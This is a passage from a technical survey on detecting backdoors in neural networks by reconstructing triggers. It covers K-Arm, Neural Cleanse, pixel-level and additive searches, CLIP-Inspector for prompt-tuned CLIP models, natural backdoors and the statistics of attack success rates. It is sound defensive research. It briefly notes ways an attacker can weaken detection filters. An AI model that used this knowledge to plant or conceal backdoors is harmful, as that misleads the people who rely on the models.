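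### K-Arm: deciding which classes to search

If a backdoor affects only one source class, the defender has to search every pair of source and target classes. With 1,000 classes, this adds 999,000 searches to the 1,000 for triggers that work on every class. Wang and colleagues' shortcut of keeping only the most promising classes after a few steps is risky here. In Shen and colleagues' example from TrojAI, the US programme for testing backdoor detectors, the shortcut discarded the true target because its mask was still larger than most of the others after ten steps.

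K-Arm treats the choice of which class or class pair to search next as a multi-armed bandit problem, like a gambler choosing which of several slot machines to play. Each class or class pair is an arm. K-Arm first gives every arm two short rounds of searching, then repeatedly chooses one arm for another round. It chooses at random 30% of the time, so that an arm with slow early progress can still get more rounds. Otherwise it chooses the arm with the best score, which combines the mask's current size with how fast it has been shrinking. The search stops when a mask is small enough or time runs out.

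Shen and colleagues tested 400 backdoored models this way and found that the true target had the smallest mask in only 60–70% of them after the first rounds, but in about 90% by the end. In the remaining 10% or so, the true target never stood out.

K-Arm also shortens the search by discarding unlikely arms in advance. Training on mislabelled images tends to raise the target class's score even for clean images of the source classes. K-Arm therefore keeps a class only if its score ranks in the top quarter for at least 65% of the clean images, or for 90% of the source class's images when it tests a pair. For one group of ImageNet models, this reduced the candidates from 1,000 classes to 20. An attacker can weaken the filter by training the network to hide the raised score, though in the paper's experiment this also reduced the model's accuracy.

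To reduce false alarms, K-Arm searches each class pair in both directions. If two classes simply look alike, a small patch should turn either into the other. A backdoor usually works only towards the target, so the patch for the reverse direction should be much larger. This check made the biggest difference to accuracy when they scanned models from TrojAI's second, third and fourth rounds:

| Method | Average accuracy | Average time per model |
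|---|---|---|
| K-Arm | 79% | 1,773 seconds |
| K-Arm, unlikely arms removed | 78% | 138 seconds |
| K-Arm, unlikely arms removed, both directions | 89% | 278 seconds |

Neural Cleanse took more than 30,000 seconds per model in these rounds. In the first round, where it did finish, it classified 72% of the models correctly, compared with 80% for TABOR and 90% for K-Arm. Shen and colleagues attribute part of the difference to Neural Cleanse searching too thoroughly, because the longer it searches clean classes, the more small, natural-looking triggers it finds.

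K-Arm replaces the MAD test with a fixed cutoff on mask size, 300 for the TrojAI models and 350 for ImageNet, so it doesn't need most classes to be clean. But the cutoff has to suit the image size, and the method doesn't cover large triggers.

### Changing the pixels directly

Tao and colleagues kept the goal of finding the smallest patch but dropped the mask. They give every colour value in the picture two adjustable numbers, r for brightening and s for darkening, which all the images in the search share:

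x' = clip(x + ½(tanh(r) + 1) − ½(tanh(s) + 1))

Tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and +1, so each of the two changes lies between 0 and 1. Each change is nearly 0 over a long range of negative values of r or s, and nearly 1 over a long range of positive ones. The method uses two curves because a single curve running from full darkening to full brightening would be steepest at zero change, and the search would rarely settle there.

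The penalty that keeps the trigger small uses a curve ten times flatter than the one that sets the brightening. If r is −2, the value brightens by only 0.018, but the penalty is 0.40. If r is 2, it brightens by 0.98 and the penalty is 0.60. The penalty for a barely visible change is therefore two thirds of the penalty for a nearly complete one, which pushes the search towards a few strong changes. In Neural Cleanse, the penalty for a mask value of 0.018 is only 0.018 times λ.

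Tao and colleagues use this formula to find patches, but it describes a perturbation trigger, so it can't exactly reproduce a mid-grey patch. The backdoor may, however, also respond to a darker or brighter version of the patch.

Their main comparisons with Neural Cleanse used clean models, so both methods reconstructed natural triggers, not ones an attacker had planted. The success rates are for images not used in the search.

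| Test on a clean model | Neural Cleanse | Tao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, average success over 90 class pairs | 65.5% | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-10, after trimming Neural Cleanse's triggers to the same size | 39.8% | 78.2% |
| ImageNet, pixels changed, eight class pairs | 25,688–29,165 | 432–822 |
| ImageNet, average success | 42.3% | 62.3% |
| ImageNet, minutes per trigger | 9.0–9.5 | 4.0–4.5 |

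On ImageNet, Neural Cleanse's triggers changed 32 to 61 times as many pixels as the new ones. The new triggers also worked better after image processing, while most of Neural Cleanse's stopped working when the image was rotated by two degrees. Both methods aimed for 90% success on the 50 images used in each ImageNet search, so their triggers were partly fitted to those images.

The gain on backdoored models was smaller. When Tao and colleagues put their search into K-Arm and ran it on 300 TrojAI models, some clean and some backdoored, accuracy rose by 2% from close to 90%. Much smaller triggers don't necessarily make a detector much better, because the masks for clean classes shrink too.

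The method did help detect four models with warping backdoors, which no fixed patch can reproduce. Neural Cleanse gave these models anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.74, below its threshold of 2, while the new search gave them indices between 2.25 and 3.15. Tao and colleagues think these models had learned simple features, such as curly lines, which a small patch can imitate.

### Fixing the area and measuring the success rate

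Neural Cleanse holds the success rate steady and compares mask sizes, so the success rate can't be used to identify the target class. When *CLIP-Inspector* applied it to classifiers adapted from CLIP, the reconstructed triggers succeeded between 99.3% and 99.7% of the time in both clean and backdoored models. The mask sizes ranged from 575 to 4,896 for the backdoored classes, compared with 9,875 in the clean model.

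In 2019, Xiang and colleagues reversed this arrangement for visible patches. They fixed a small square in advance and measured the largest fraction of one class's images that a pattern inside it could make the model misclassify as another class, which they called the maximum achievable misclassification fraction. A class pair with a backdoor should reach a high fraction even with a small square, while a clean pair should need a much larger one.

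The defender now searches only for the colours inside the square, not for the mask, which avoids multiplying two unknowns. For each pair of source and target classes, the defender looks for colours that maximise the total target-class probability over the clean source images, then measures the fraction of those images that the model then assigns to the target class. The defender repeats this for squares 8% to 22% as wide as the picture, or 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 pixels for a picture 32 pixels wide. They average the five fractions for each pair and compare the highest average with a threshold. A model with ten classes needs 450 searches, and one with 100 classes needs 49,500.

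Xiang and colleagues tested this on nine attacks across five datasets, each with one source class. The triggers included a butterfly, a rainbow, bullet holes and sunglasses. Any threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 separated all nine backdoored models from their clean versions, and the pair with the highest fraction was always the attacker's. The method also detected three more attacks in which every class except the target was a source.

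Neural Cleanse detected only two of the nine. This comparison puts it at a disadvantage because Xiang and colleagues ran the version that looks for one trigger for all source classes. Wang and colleagues had already described a version for class pairs and used it successfully on a digit classifier with a single pair.

The square can be small because part of a visible trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, as the cropping tests showed. It can go almost anywhere if the trigger's position varied during training. Xiang and colleagues normally put it in the top left corner. When they tried the other three corners on the butterfly model, the method still clearly distinguished backdoored from clean networks.

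However, if a patch never moved during training, the network may respond to it only in that place, as happened when the butterfly was always in the bottom left corner. A search in the top left corner could easily miss such a backdoor. The white squares that Wang and colleagues used never moved either, so the two methods suit different triggers, and success with one method is weak evidence that the other would work.

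The largest square should also be smaller than the objects in the pictures. Otherwise, the search can paint a recognisable object of the target class, and even a clean model will correctly change its prediction. Too few clean images also cause false alarms, since it is easier to find a pattern that changes the model's prediction on five images than on 200. In one experiment, the clean model's fraction rose quickly towards 1 with ten or fewer images per class. Xiang and colleagues suggest a lower threshold here, but that would produce more false alarms, so a higher one seems better.

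### Patch reconstruction in 2025 and 2026

*InverTune* (2025) extends the mask-and-pattern search from ordinary classifiers to CLIP, which has no fixed list of classes. CLIP converts pictures and texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and matches pictures with texts whose embeddings are close together. InverTune uses these embeddings to optimise the mask and pattern without training a substitute network, and typically finishes within a few hundred steps.

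*InverTune* also claims that this form of search can reconstruct triggers spread across the whole image, as well as global transformations. For a warp, though, the search can at best find a different change that has the same effect on the model.

DeBackdoor, a 2025 method by Popovic and colleagues, needs only the model's outputs, so a defender could use it on a model that they can query but whose weights they can't access. As *Checkerboard* (2026) describes it, the defender chooses a template for the trigger and searches within it by simulated annealing. Simulated annealing makes random changes, keeps the ones that help and occasionally accepts one that doesn't, so that the search can escape a local optimum.

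DeBackdoor flags a model when the trigger it finds for any class has a success rate above a high threshold, typically 0.90. Like Xiang and colleagues' method, it limits the form of the trigger and then tests how well the best one works. The range of allowed triggers therefore has to be narrow enough that none passes the threshold on a clean model, and broad enough to include something close to the attacker's patch.

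## How is an added perturbation reconstructed from the model?

An added pattern has no mask, so a defender has less to search for than with a patch. The 2019 detector by Xiang and colleagues reconstructs a pattern for every class pair, then tests statistically whether any of them is suspiciously small.

### Searching for the smallest pattern

For each source class and target class t, the defender wants the smallest pattern v that moves at least a fraction π of the clean source images to the target class. Xiang and colleagues set π to 0.8 and minimise this loss, averaged over the source images:

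J(v) = −p(t | clip(x + v))

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the target class. The search has four steps:

1. Set every number in v to zero.
2. Calculate how a slight increase in each number would change the loss.
3. Change all the numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Add v to the source images, clip them and count how many the model now assigns to the target class. If the fraction is below π, go back to step 2. Otherwise, stop and record the size of v.

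The loss has no penalty for size, so the defender doesn't have to choose a λ, as Neural Cleanse requires. The pattern stays small because it starts at zero and the search stops as soon as enough images have changed class. With large steps, the search can overshoot and return a bigger pattern than necessary, while with very small steps it takes a long time.

The search may not find the smallest pattern that works, but detection only requires the pattern to be much smaller for the attacker's class pair than for the others, so the details of the search don't matter much. Xiang and colleagues tried a loss that ignores images once they have moved, and another that ignores images the model misclassified from the start. Neither changed the result for more than one model in any group of 25. With π anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, they detected at least 80% of the models with a four-pixel trigger.

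A patch search needs a mask because its colour pattern would otherwise overwrite the whole picture. Zeros in an added pattern v leave pixels unchanged, so v alone specifies where the trigger is and how strong it is. For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the defender adjusts 3,072 numbers, compared with 4,096 for a patch (3,072 colour values and 1,024 mask values). One reason the patch search gets stuck is that it multiplies two unknowns, the mask and the colour pattern, which the search for v never does.

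### Universal adversarial perturbations

Attackers can run a similar search on a network that nobody has tampered with. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed that a single, almost invisible pattern can make a state-of-the-art classifier mislabel most natural images. The survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes one way to build such a pattern, which is to go through the images in turn and add to it the smallest extra change that makes the model mislabel each one.

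*Adversarial Examples* (2018) defines a universal perturbation as one that stays within a size limit and changes the model's label for at least a set fraction of images. Xiang and colleagues also set a fraction, but minimise the perturbation's size instead of limiting it. They also specify the source and target classes, whereas an ordinary universal perturbation only has to make the label wrong. *CD-UAP* (2020), which develops universal perturbations for chosen classes, notes that earlier methods gave the attacker no control over which classes to attack.

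Because clean models have such patterns too, the defender has to compare their sizes.

### From pattern sizes to a decision

A model with ten classes has 90 class pairs, so the search produces 90 pattern sizes. Xiang and colleagues take the reciprocal of each, which turns unusually small sizes into unusually large values. A size of 0.1 becomes 10, for example, and a size of 1.25 becomes 0.8.

They assume that the model has at most one target class, which can appear in only nine of the 90 pairs. They therefore set aside the nine largest reciprocals and use the other 81 to estimate what clean pairs look like. They fit these 81 with a gamma distribution, a curve for positive values with a long right tail.

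The fit has to account for these 81 values being the smallest. If the model is clean, the nine largest are ordinary values too, and a curve fitted without accounting for them would have too short a tail. Xiang and colleagues therefore fit only the part of the curve below the smallest of the nine, and that part determines the rest of the curve.

The last step is to calculate how likely it is that the largest of 90 clean values would be at least as large as the one observed, r:

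p-value = 1 − G(r)⁹⁰

G(r) is the fraction of the fitted distribution that lies below r. If r is larger than 99.9% of the distribution, the p-value is 1 − 0.999⁹⁰, about 0.086. This is too high to flag the model at the usual threshold of 0.05, because one of 90 values could easily be that large by chance. If r is larger than 99.99%, the p-value is about 0.009, and the defender flags the model. Unlike the fixed MAD threshold of 2, this test becomes stricter as the number of classes grows. The formula treats the 90 values as independent, which is only approximately true because many pairs share a class.

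Setting aside the largest values was essential. When Xiang and colleagues fitted the curve to all 90 values, they detected only 44% to 52% of the backdoored models, because the backdoor's values lengthened the curve's tail and so no longer looked unusual.

The search can also find a small pattern for a pair of classes that the model already confuses. If the model labels many automobiles as trucks without any added pattern, the search has fewer automobiles left to move into the truck class. Xiang and colleagues correct for this by estimating how large a pattern would have caused the existing confusion and adding that to the recorded size. They warn that two classes can be very similar even if the model does not often confuse them, and that such a pair might need a pattern as small as a real backdoor's.

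### How well did it work?

Xiang and colleagues trained 100 networks on CIFAR-10, in four groups of 25. In the first group, the trigger changed one colour value in each of four pixels and had an l2 size of 0.6. In the second, the trigger was a chessboard pattern with an l2 size of 0.2. Both groups had automobiles as the source class and trucks as the target. The third group used the same kind of chessboard, but all nine classes other than the target were sources. The fourth group had no backdoor. The triggers worked on 97% to 99% of test images on average. The defender had 100 clean images per class.

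The table compares the basic version of the search with Neural Cleanse, whose default version penalises the l1 size of the mask:

| Method | Four pixels, one source | Chessboard, one source | Chessboard, nine sources | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | 92% | 92% | 100% | 0% |
| Neural Cleanse, l1 size | 36% | 16% | 100% | 16% |
| Neural Cleanse, l2 size | 56% | 64% | 100% | 28% |

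Xiang and colleagues counted a detection by their method only if it identified a class pair used in the attack, but they counted one by Neural Cleanse if it identified just the target class. Under the looser criterion, their method would have detected all the chessboards. The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but 25 clean models are too few to measure a low false-alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a 7% chance of flagging none of the 25.

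The method doesn't need many images. With ten per class, it detected more than 80% of the models with a four-pixel trigger, and using more than 25 per class improved detection only slightly. It took about 12 minutes per model, compared with 15 for Neural Cleanse. Although it runs nine times as many searches, each one uses images from one class instead of nine.

The reconstructed chessboards looked like the real ones. The one reconstructed four-pixel trigger that Xiang and colleagues show is concentrated around just one of the four pixels, so the other three were evidently unnecessary.

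The reconstruction can also be much weaker than the attacker's trigger. In another 25 models, the attacker's chessboard had an l2 size of 1.2, close to the average of 1.24 that clean class pairs needed, so a reconstruction of that size would not have looked suspicious. The search returned chessboards with an average size of 0.10, and the test detected all 25 models. The networks had learned to respond to the pattern at a small fraction of its training strength, and the search stopped as soon as it reached that level.

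### Collateral damage

Xiang and colleagues measured the collateral damage in the single-source groups by adding each trigger to images from the eight classes that were neither source nor target. In many of the models, a large share of the images from some of these classes was also classified as the target. They attribute this to similarity between classes. The network learns to classify an automobile with the pattern as a truck, and it can do the same with an image that resembles an automobile when the pattern is added.

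Whenever the detector named a source class that the attacker had not intended, the real trigger still made the model classify more than 88% of that class's images as the target class.

Collateral damage is another reason to set aside nine values when fitting the curve, since an attack on a single source class can produce several small patterns. It also prevents the defender from telling how many source classes the attacker chose. An attack on one source class that also affects four others may look the same as an attack on five, so Xiang and colleagues report only the pair with the smallest pattern.

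### Why did Neural Cleanse miss so many?

A search for patches can find an added pattern. Neural Cleanse detected every model in the third group, which had the same kind of chessboard as the second. The two groups differed mainly in the number of source classes.

As in their test on visible patches, Xiang and colleagues used the version of Neural Cleanse that looks for one trigger for all source classes, rather than the version for class pairs. If the backdoor works only on automobiles, the search must find another change that makes the model assign frogs and ships to the target class, and the mask may be as large as for a clean class. Neural Cleanse probably detected some of the single-source models because of collateral damage, meaning that the backdoor also worked on some images from other classes.

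Detection also depended on how Neural Cleanse measured size. When Xiang and colleagues replaced the l1 size with the l2 size, which favours faint patterns, Neural Cleanse detected 64% of the single-source chessboards instead of 16%. However, false alarms rose from four of the 25 clean models to seven.

The test also used different settings from the original Neural Cleanse. Xiang and colleagues again kept λ fixed, and they stopped at 80% success instead of 99%. For some target classes, the search couldn't reach 80%, and they left those classes out of the MAD test. Their results are therefore good evidence against assuming that every class is a source, but weaker evidence about how well a mask can represent an added pattern.

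### Searching in the features instead of the pixels

The pixel search assumes that the attacker added a fixed pattern. To relax this assumption, Xiang and colleagues split the network after its first convolutional layer, which computes weighted sums, called features, over small neighbourhoods of pixels. They search for a fixed change to these features and keep the rest of the method the same.

The feature search still covers perturbation triggers, because adding a fixed pattern to the pixels also adds a fixed pattern to their weighted sums, except where pixel values are clipped. The search detected 88% of the four-pixel models and all the models in both chessboard groups, and it flagged none of the 25 clean models.

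It also detected the trigger that multiplies every other pixel by 1.02, with a p-value of 2 × 10⁻¹³, and identified the correct class pair. Patches are a better test of the generalisation, because the pixel search fails on them. Xiang and colleagues describe the results on other kinds of trigger as a proof of concept.

It isn't clear why the feature search works on patches, since a patch doesn't change the features by a fixed amount either. It may work because the changed features need not match any real image, which gives the search more freedom to imitate the patch's effect. But the search produces a change to the features, so a defender can't view the result as an image or subtract it from one.

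### Cleaning a training set

Reconstruction can also help someone who has the training images but doesn't know which are clean. In *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Detection*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) train a network on all the images and reconstruct a pattern from it. If they detect a backdoor, they use the subtraction test to find the altered images in the target class.

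For this purpose, the pattern has to resemble the attacker's trigger more closely than it does for detection. They therefore use a loss with two terms:

loss = −log p(t | clip(x + v)) − log(1 − p(t | clip(z − v)))

Here x is an image labelled as the source class, z is an image labelled as the target class, and each term is an average over its images. The first term falls when adding the pattern makes the model classify source images as the target class. The second falls when subtracting the pattern from images labelled as the target class makes the model classify them as something else, as should happen for the altered images among them.

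They compared this loss with the 2019 one on six attacks, each with one source class. The table shows the percentage of altered images that each identified for three of the triggers:

| Trigger | 2019 loss | Two-term loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 0% | 94.8% |
| Cross | 3.8% | 95.6% |
| L shape | 96.0% | 98.6% |

With the 2019 loss, the search had found only a piece of the chessboard. Adding this piece changed the model's prediction, but subtracting it left the rest of the chessboard in place. In the 2019 experiments, the same loss had produced a recognisable chessboard. The networks, trigger strengths and values of π all differed, so it isn't clear which of them caused the different result.

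The full experiment combined six patterns with one, three or nine source classes and two network designs, for a total of 36 attacks. The method detected all of them, with one false alarm in 12 runs on clean data. It removed between 83% and 100% of the altered images, along with up to 21% of the clean images in the target class. Accuracy on clean test images did not noticeably fall after retraining.

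For a four-pixel trigger, the search again returned one pixel. This reconstruction worked on 99.0% of test images, compared with 97.0% for the attacker's own trigger. The network had therefore learned to rely on that pixel, even though the other three were in every altered image.

Cleaning worked less well with strong triggers. When Xiang and colleagues raised the strength of the chessboard from 1/255 to 9/255, they still detected the attack, but the percentage of altered images they removed fell from 95.8% to 71.3%. The search probably stopped at a weak copy of the pattern, so subtracting that copy left most of a strong pattern in place.

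Both searches become slow when there are many classes, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of classes. CIFAR-10 has 90 pairs, and reconstruction took about 46 minutes, nearly as long as training the network. CIFAR-100, with 100 classes, has 9,900 pairs.

### CLIP-Inspector: limiting the strength and comparing success

*CLIP-Inspector*, from April 2026, applies an additive search to CLIP models after prompt tuning. Prompt tuning adapts CLIP to a new set of classes without changing the encoders, which convert pictures and texts into embeddings. Instead, the provider trains a small extra network that uses each picture to adjust the text descriptions of the classes. A backdoor in this network can move the target class's description towards the picture's embedding while leaving that embedding almost unchanged. Detectors that look for tampering in the encoders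 would therefore miss this backdoor.

The defender searches for one pattern per target class, not one per class pair. Each change is limited to 4/255, or about 0.016, but the pattern can cover the whole picture. The defender then compares how well the patterns work, much as Xiang and colleagues did for patches when they fixed the size of the square.

For a candidate class c, the search minimises this loss, averaged over the images:

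loss = −(similarity to c − highest similarity to any other class)

For example, if a picture's embedding has a similarity of 0.20 to the description of the target class and 0.26 to the closest other class, the loss is 0.06. Raising both similarities equally would not lower the loss, so the search has to move the target class ahead of the closest other class, which changes the prediction. In tests on four datasets, patterns found with this loss for the backdoored class worked on 91.1% of images, compared with 81.5% for the usual cross-entropy loss, −log p. Patterns for other classes worked on about 5% of images with either loss.

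The search starts from a random pattern and makes one pass through 1,000 unlabelled pictures, in about 32 steps. After each step, it cuts any value beyond the limit back to 4/255. The pictures come from a general collection and don't show any of the candidate classes. Using pictures that match the classifier's subject raised the average success rate only from 95.3% to 98.6%.

With 100 pictures instead of 1,000, the average success rate fell to 60%. But one pass through 100 pictures takes only about four steps, so the shorter search may account for some of this drop.

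For each class, the defender measures the pattern's success rate on other unrelated pictures and the average loss during the search. A backdoored class should have a high success rate and a low loss. The method combines the two into one score and flags the model if any class scores at least two standard deviations above the mean.

This threshold looks loose for 50 candidate classes. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the highest of 50 would exceed it in about two thirds of clean models. In a supplementary test, *CLIP-Inspector* also treats a score as invalid if the pattern's success rate is below 50%. A rule like this could prevent many false alarms, because in one clean model the most successful pattern worked on only 34% of images.

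The main test had 50 models, one clean and four backdoored for each of ten datasets. *CLIP-Inspector* classified 47 of them (94%) correctly, missing two backdoored models and flagging one clean model. That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because 40 of the 50 models had backdoors and a detector that flagged every model would have been right 80% of the time.

A better measure is the AUROC, the probability that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one; 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUROC was 0.973 for *CLIP-Inspector*, 0.687 for Tao and colleagues' pixel search and 0.495 for Neural Cleanse. Each value was still based on only ten clean models. The next table shows how many target classes each method identified, out of ten for each kind of trigger.

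| Trigger | *CLIP-Inspector* | Tao and colleagues | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint added pattern, at most 4/255 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Visible blended noise | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Faint pattern on about 3% of pixels | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Warp | 8 | 2 | 1 |

The blended noise changed some pixels by 40/255 or more, at least ten times the search's limit. The search still found a pattern within the limit that had a similar effect, as it had for Xiang and colleagues' strong chessboards. For the warps, it evidently found another small change that activated the same backdoor.

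All three errors were on datasets of textures, satellite photographs and aircraft models, where even the clean models were only 32% to 50% accurate on classes they hadn't seen during tuning. *CLIP-Inspector* attributes the errors to classes that are hard to tell apart, which would also make it easier for a small pattern to change which of those classes a clean model predicts.

The reconstructed patterns also helped repair the models. Briefly training the backdoored models on images that contained the pattern but had their correct labels reduced the attackers' average success rate from 84.4% to 6.1%, without lowering accuracy on clean images. Training on clean images alone reduced the success rate to 64.6%, and using a pattern reconstructed for the wrong class reduced it to 47.0%. The repair therefore depended on having the right pattern, although clean images alone were almost as effective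 against the faint pattern on 3% of pixels.

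## What does the attack success rate of a reconstructed trigger prove?

Defenders measure the attack success rate (ASR) of a reconstructed trigger for several purposes, and what a high ASR means depends on the purpose.

Neural Cleanse, the patch search by Wang and colleagues, requires the trigger it reconstructs for each class to reach a set attack success rate, so the rate doesn't distinguish one class from another. The same is true of searches for added patterns that stop at a set success rate, such as 80%. Wang and colleagues found that the exact threshold made little difference to detection.

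When the defender fixes the trigger's area or strength in advance, as in the misclassification-fraction test for small squares, the attack success rate can differ between classes and serves as the test statistic. An unusually high rate is evidence of a backdoor.

A defender can also apply the reconstructed trigger to clean images that the search didn't use. This shows whether the trigger works in general or only on the images it was fitted to.

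After a repair, the defender wants the attack success rate to be low. They don't have the attacker's trigger, so they test the reconstructed one. In the traffic-sign network that Wang and colleagues repaired by switching off neurons, both triggers' success rates fell together. In the Trojan Attack model with the square, though, the attacker's trigger still worked most of the time after the reconstructed one had mostly stopped working. A defender who tested only the reconstructed trigger would have thought the repair had succeeded.

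Researchers also compare reconstruction methods by the attack success rates of the triggers they return. *UNICORN* (2023) compares its own search, which is designed for many kinds of trigger, with Neural Cleanse, K-Arm and TABOR in this way. A method can score well by finding any change that works, even if the attacker used a different one.

### Why a high rate is easy to reach

A defender who is allowed to change the input enough can make almost any model predict any class. Suppose the mask in the patch formula is 1 everywhere and the pattern u is a photograph of a speed-limit sign. The "trigger" then replaces every stop-sign image with that photograph. A clean model correctly classifies the photograph as a speed-limit sign, so the "trigger" has an ASR of 100%.

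A strong enough added pattern can do the same by turning every picture into one black-and-white drawing of a speed-limit sign.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, exclude such cases by requiring that a person would still assign the altered picture to its original class. A person can't check the picture at every step of a search, so defenders limit or penalise the size of the change instead.

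Size is informative because the smallest change that works for the target class, δ, can't be larger than the attacker's own trigger, T:

δ ≤ |T|

A clean class has no such limit. *BEAGLE* (2023), a paper on backdoor forensics, accordingly describes Neural Cleanse as reporting a backdoor only when an exceptionally small trigger reaches a high ASR. Neither a small size nor a high ASR is enough alone. For example, a trigger that changes nothing is as small as possible but has no effect.

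*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023) compares triggers reconstructed from backdoored and clean image encoders. The attacker's trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner. The triggers from backdoored encoders used far fewer pixels than those from clean encoders and tended to cluster towards that corner. In one example, the trigger from the clean encoder was scattered over almost the whole picture.

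The inequality implies that a small change exists if the model has a backdoor with a small trigger, but a small change can also exist without a backdoor.

### How much can a few images show?

Suppose that a reconstructed trigger moves 16 of 20 held-out images to the target class. The ASR is 80%, but another 20 images could easily have given a different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard estimate of this uncertainty:

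(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of images, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Images moved | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 160 of 200 | 80% | 74% to 85% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 80% | 77% to 82% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |

A defender who flags every trigger with an attack success rate above 90% can't tell from 20 images whether this one is above the threshold. Even if the trigger works on all 20, its true rate could be below 90%.

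Testing many classes makes the problem worse, because the defender looks for the highest rate. If ten clean classes each had a true rate of 60%, each would have about a 5% chance of scoring at least 16 out of 20. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one class did so would be about 41%.

These intervals apply only to images that the search didn't use. The search selects a pattern because it works on the fitting images, so the rate on those images is too optimistic. In the ImageNet experiments by Tao and colleagues, the pixel-by-pixel search had a target of 90% on the fitting images, but its triggers averaged only 62% on validation images. With the same target, a search adapted from CW, an older method for making adversarial examples, produced triggers that worked on 0% to 4% of the validation images.

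Those validation rates are uncertain because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class. The highest rate that Tao and colleagues report, 72%, has a 95% interval of about 58% to 83%.

A small set of images is harder to split into a fitting set and a test set. *UNICORN* assumes ten clean images per class by default. A defender who kept five per class for testing could measure the ASR for one source class only in steps of 20 percentage points.

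### Natural triggers

A trigger can be small and work on new images even if nobody attacked the model. Tao and colleagues call the underlying weakness a natural backdoor. They downloaded 56 normally trained models, 40 of them image classifiers, and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Existing detectors designed for planted backdoors found at most 65.

The clearest example is a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels for an ImageNet classifier. It covers 0.9% of the picture and made the model assign 93.82% of all 50,000 validation images to one class. The planted patch used for comparison covers 4.6% of the picture, about five times the area.

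The other triggers in this table come from the pixel-by-pixel search, and each redirects only one source class. All the success rates were measured on images that the search didn't use.

| Clean model | Redirection | Pixels changed | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | all classes to one target | about 480 (0.9%) | 93.8% |
| ImageNet | turtles to snowbirds | 432 (0.9%) | 72% |
| ImageNet | turtles to kangaroos | 822 (1.6%) | 70% |
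| CIFAR-10 | aeroplanes to dogs | 39 (3.8%) | 83% |

For comparison, the white squares that Wang and colleagues planted covered 1% to 2% of the image. No single cutoff on size and success rate would separate these natural triggers from planted ones. A detector can still compare classes within one model, but this comparison fails if one clean class has a much smaller natural trigger than the others.

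Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data, and partly to the network's design and training. For example, if one person in a set of face photographs always wears the same unusual glasses, a network may learn to recognise that person by the glasses. It could then misidentify anyone else who wears them, even though all the training labels were correct.

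Training can also make natural triggers larger. Tao and colleagues took a clean classifier for photographs of house numbers and retrained it on images that contained reconstructed triggers. The average size of the triggers their search found rose from 33 to 83, while accuracy fell from 95.15% to 94.18%. A size cutoff based on ordinary models might therefore not suit a model hardened in this way.

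Researchers disagree about whether flagging a natural trigger is an error. Papers on detection usually count it as a false alarm, because nobody tampered with the model. Tao and colleagues argue that natural backdoors are as dangerous as planted ones, since an attacker who has the model can search for them. Wang and colleagues describe wrongly flagged classes as a useful warning, because those classes are easier to attack than the rest. Retraining two models against these triggers reduced their accuracy by less than 1%.

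The attack success rate of a reconstructed trigger shows how well the trigger works, but neither the rate nor the trigger's size can show whether the trigger was planted. Defenders need to know this to decide whether to trust the model's supplier, but not to make the model safer, since they can retrain it against any small trigger that works.

### Success without resemblance

Even when a model has a planted backdoor, a reconstructed trigger that works may look quite different from the attacker's, as it did in the two Trojan Attack models.

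The size of the reconstructed trigger also depends on the search method. For one backdoored model from the TrojAI programme, Tao and colleagues reconstructed a trigger of 86 pixels, while Neural Cleanse returned one of 381. For another model, the sizes were 351 and 616 pixels. The attackers had varied the trigger's position during training, so a good reconstruction could be anywhere in the picture.

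Researchers who planted the backdoor themselves can measure how closely a reconstruction matches the original, which is known as its fidelity.

| Measure | What it compares | What it is useful for |
|---|---|---|
| ASR | how often the model predicts the target class | checking that the change works |
| Mask overlap | the areas that the two patches cover | finding the patch in photographs |
| Pixel distance | the values of the two patterns | subtracting an added pattern from images |
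| Feature similarity | the neurons that the two triggers activate | filtering inputs and switching off neurons |

Mask overlap can be misleading if the attacker varied the trigger's position. Suppose the attacker's patch is a 4×4-pixel square and the reconstruction covers 12 of its 16 pixels and no others. The reconstruction's F1 score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, is 24/28, or 0.86. An exact copy of the patch in the opposite corner of the image would score 0, yet it might work just as well.

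Pixel distance can be misleading too. Suppose a trigger adds 0.3 to one colour value in each of four pixels, and the network has learned to rely on only one of those pixels. A reconstruction that makes only that pixel's change may work every time. Its l2 distance from the attacker's trigger is √(3 × 0.3²), or 0.52. An empty pattern, which would never work, is only slightly further away, at 0.60.

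These measures still matter for some purposes. A defender needs all four pixels to clean a training set by subtraction, and needs to know what the yellow square looks like to find the photographs that contain it.

To compare internal features, Wang and colleagues identified the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded most strongly to the backdoor. These neurons alone were enough to keep the attack working. They then measured the average activation of these neurons for clean images and for images with each trigger:

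| Model | Clean images | Reconstructed trigger | Attacker's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.19 | 4.20 | 4.74 |
| Traffic signs | 42.86 | 270.11 | 304.05 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 137.21 | 1,003.56 | 1,172.29 |
| Faces, 65 people | 5.38 | 19.28 | 25.88 |
| Trojan Attack, square | 2.14 | 8.10 | 17.11 |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 1.20 | 6.93 | 13.97 |

In the first four models, the reconstructed trigger produced 74% to 89% as much activation as the attacker's trigger. In the Trojan Attack models, it produced only about half as much, even though its success rate was just as high.

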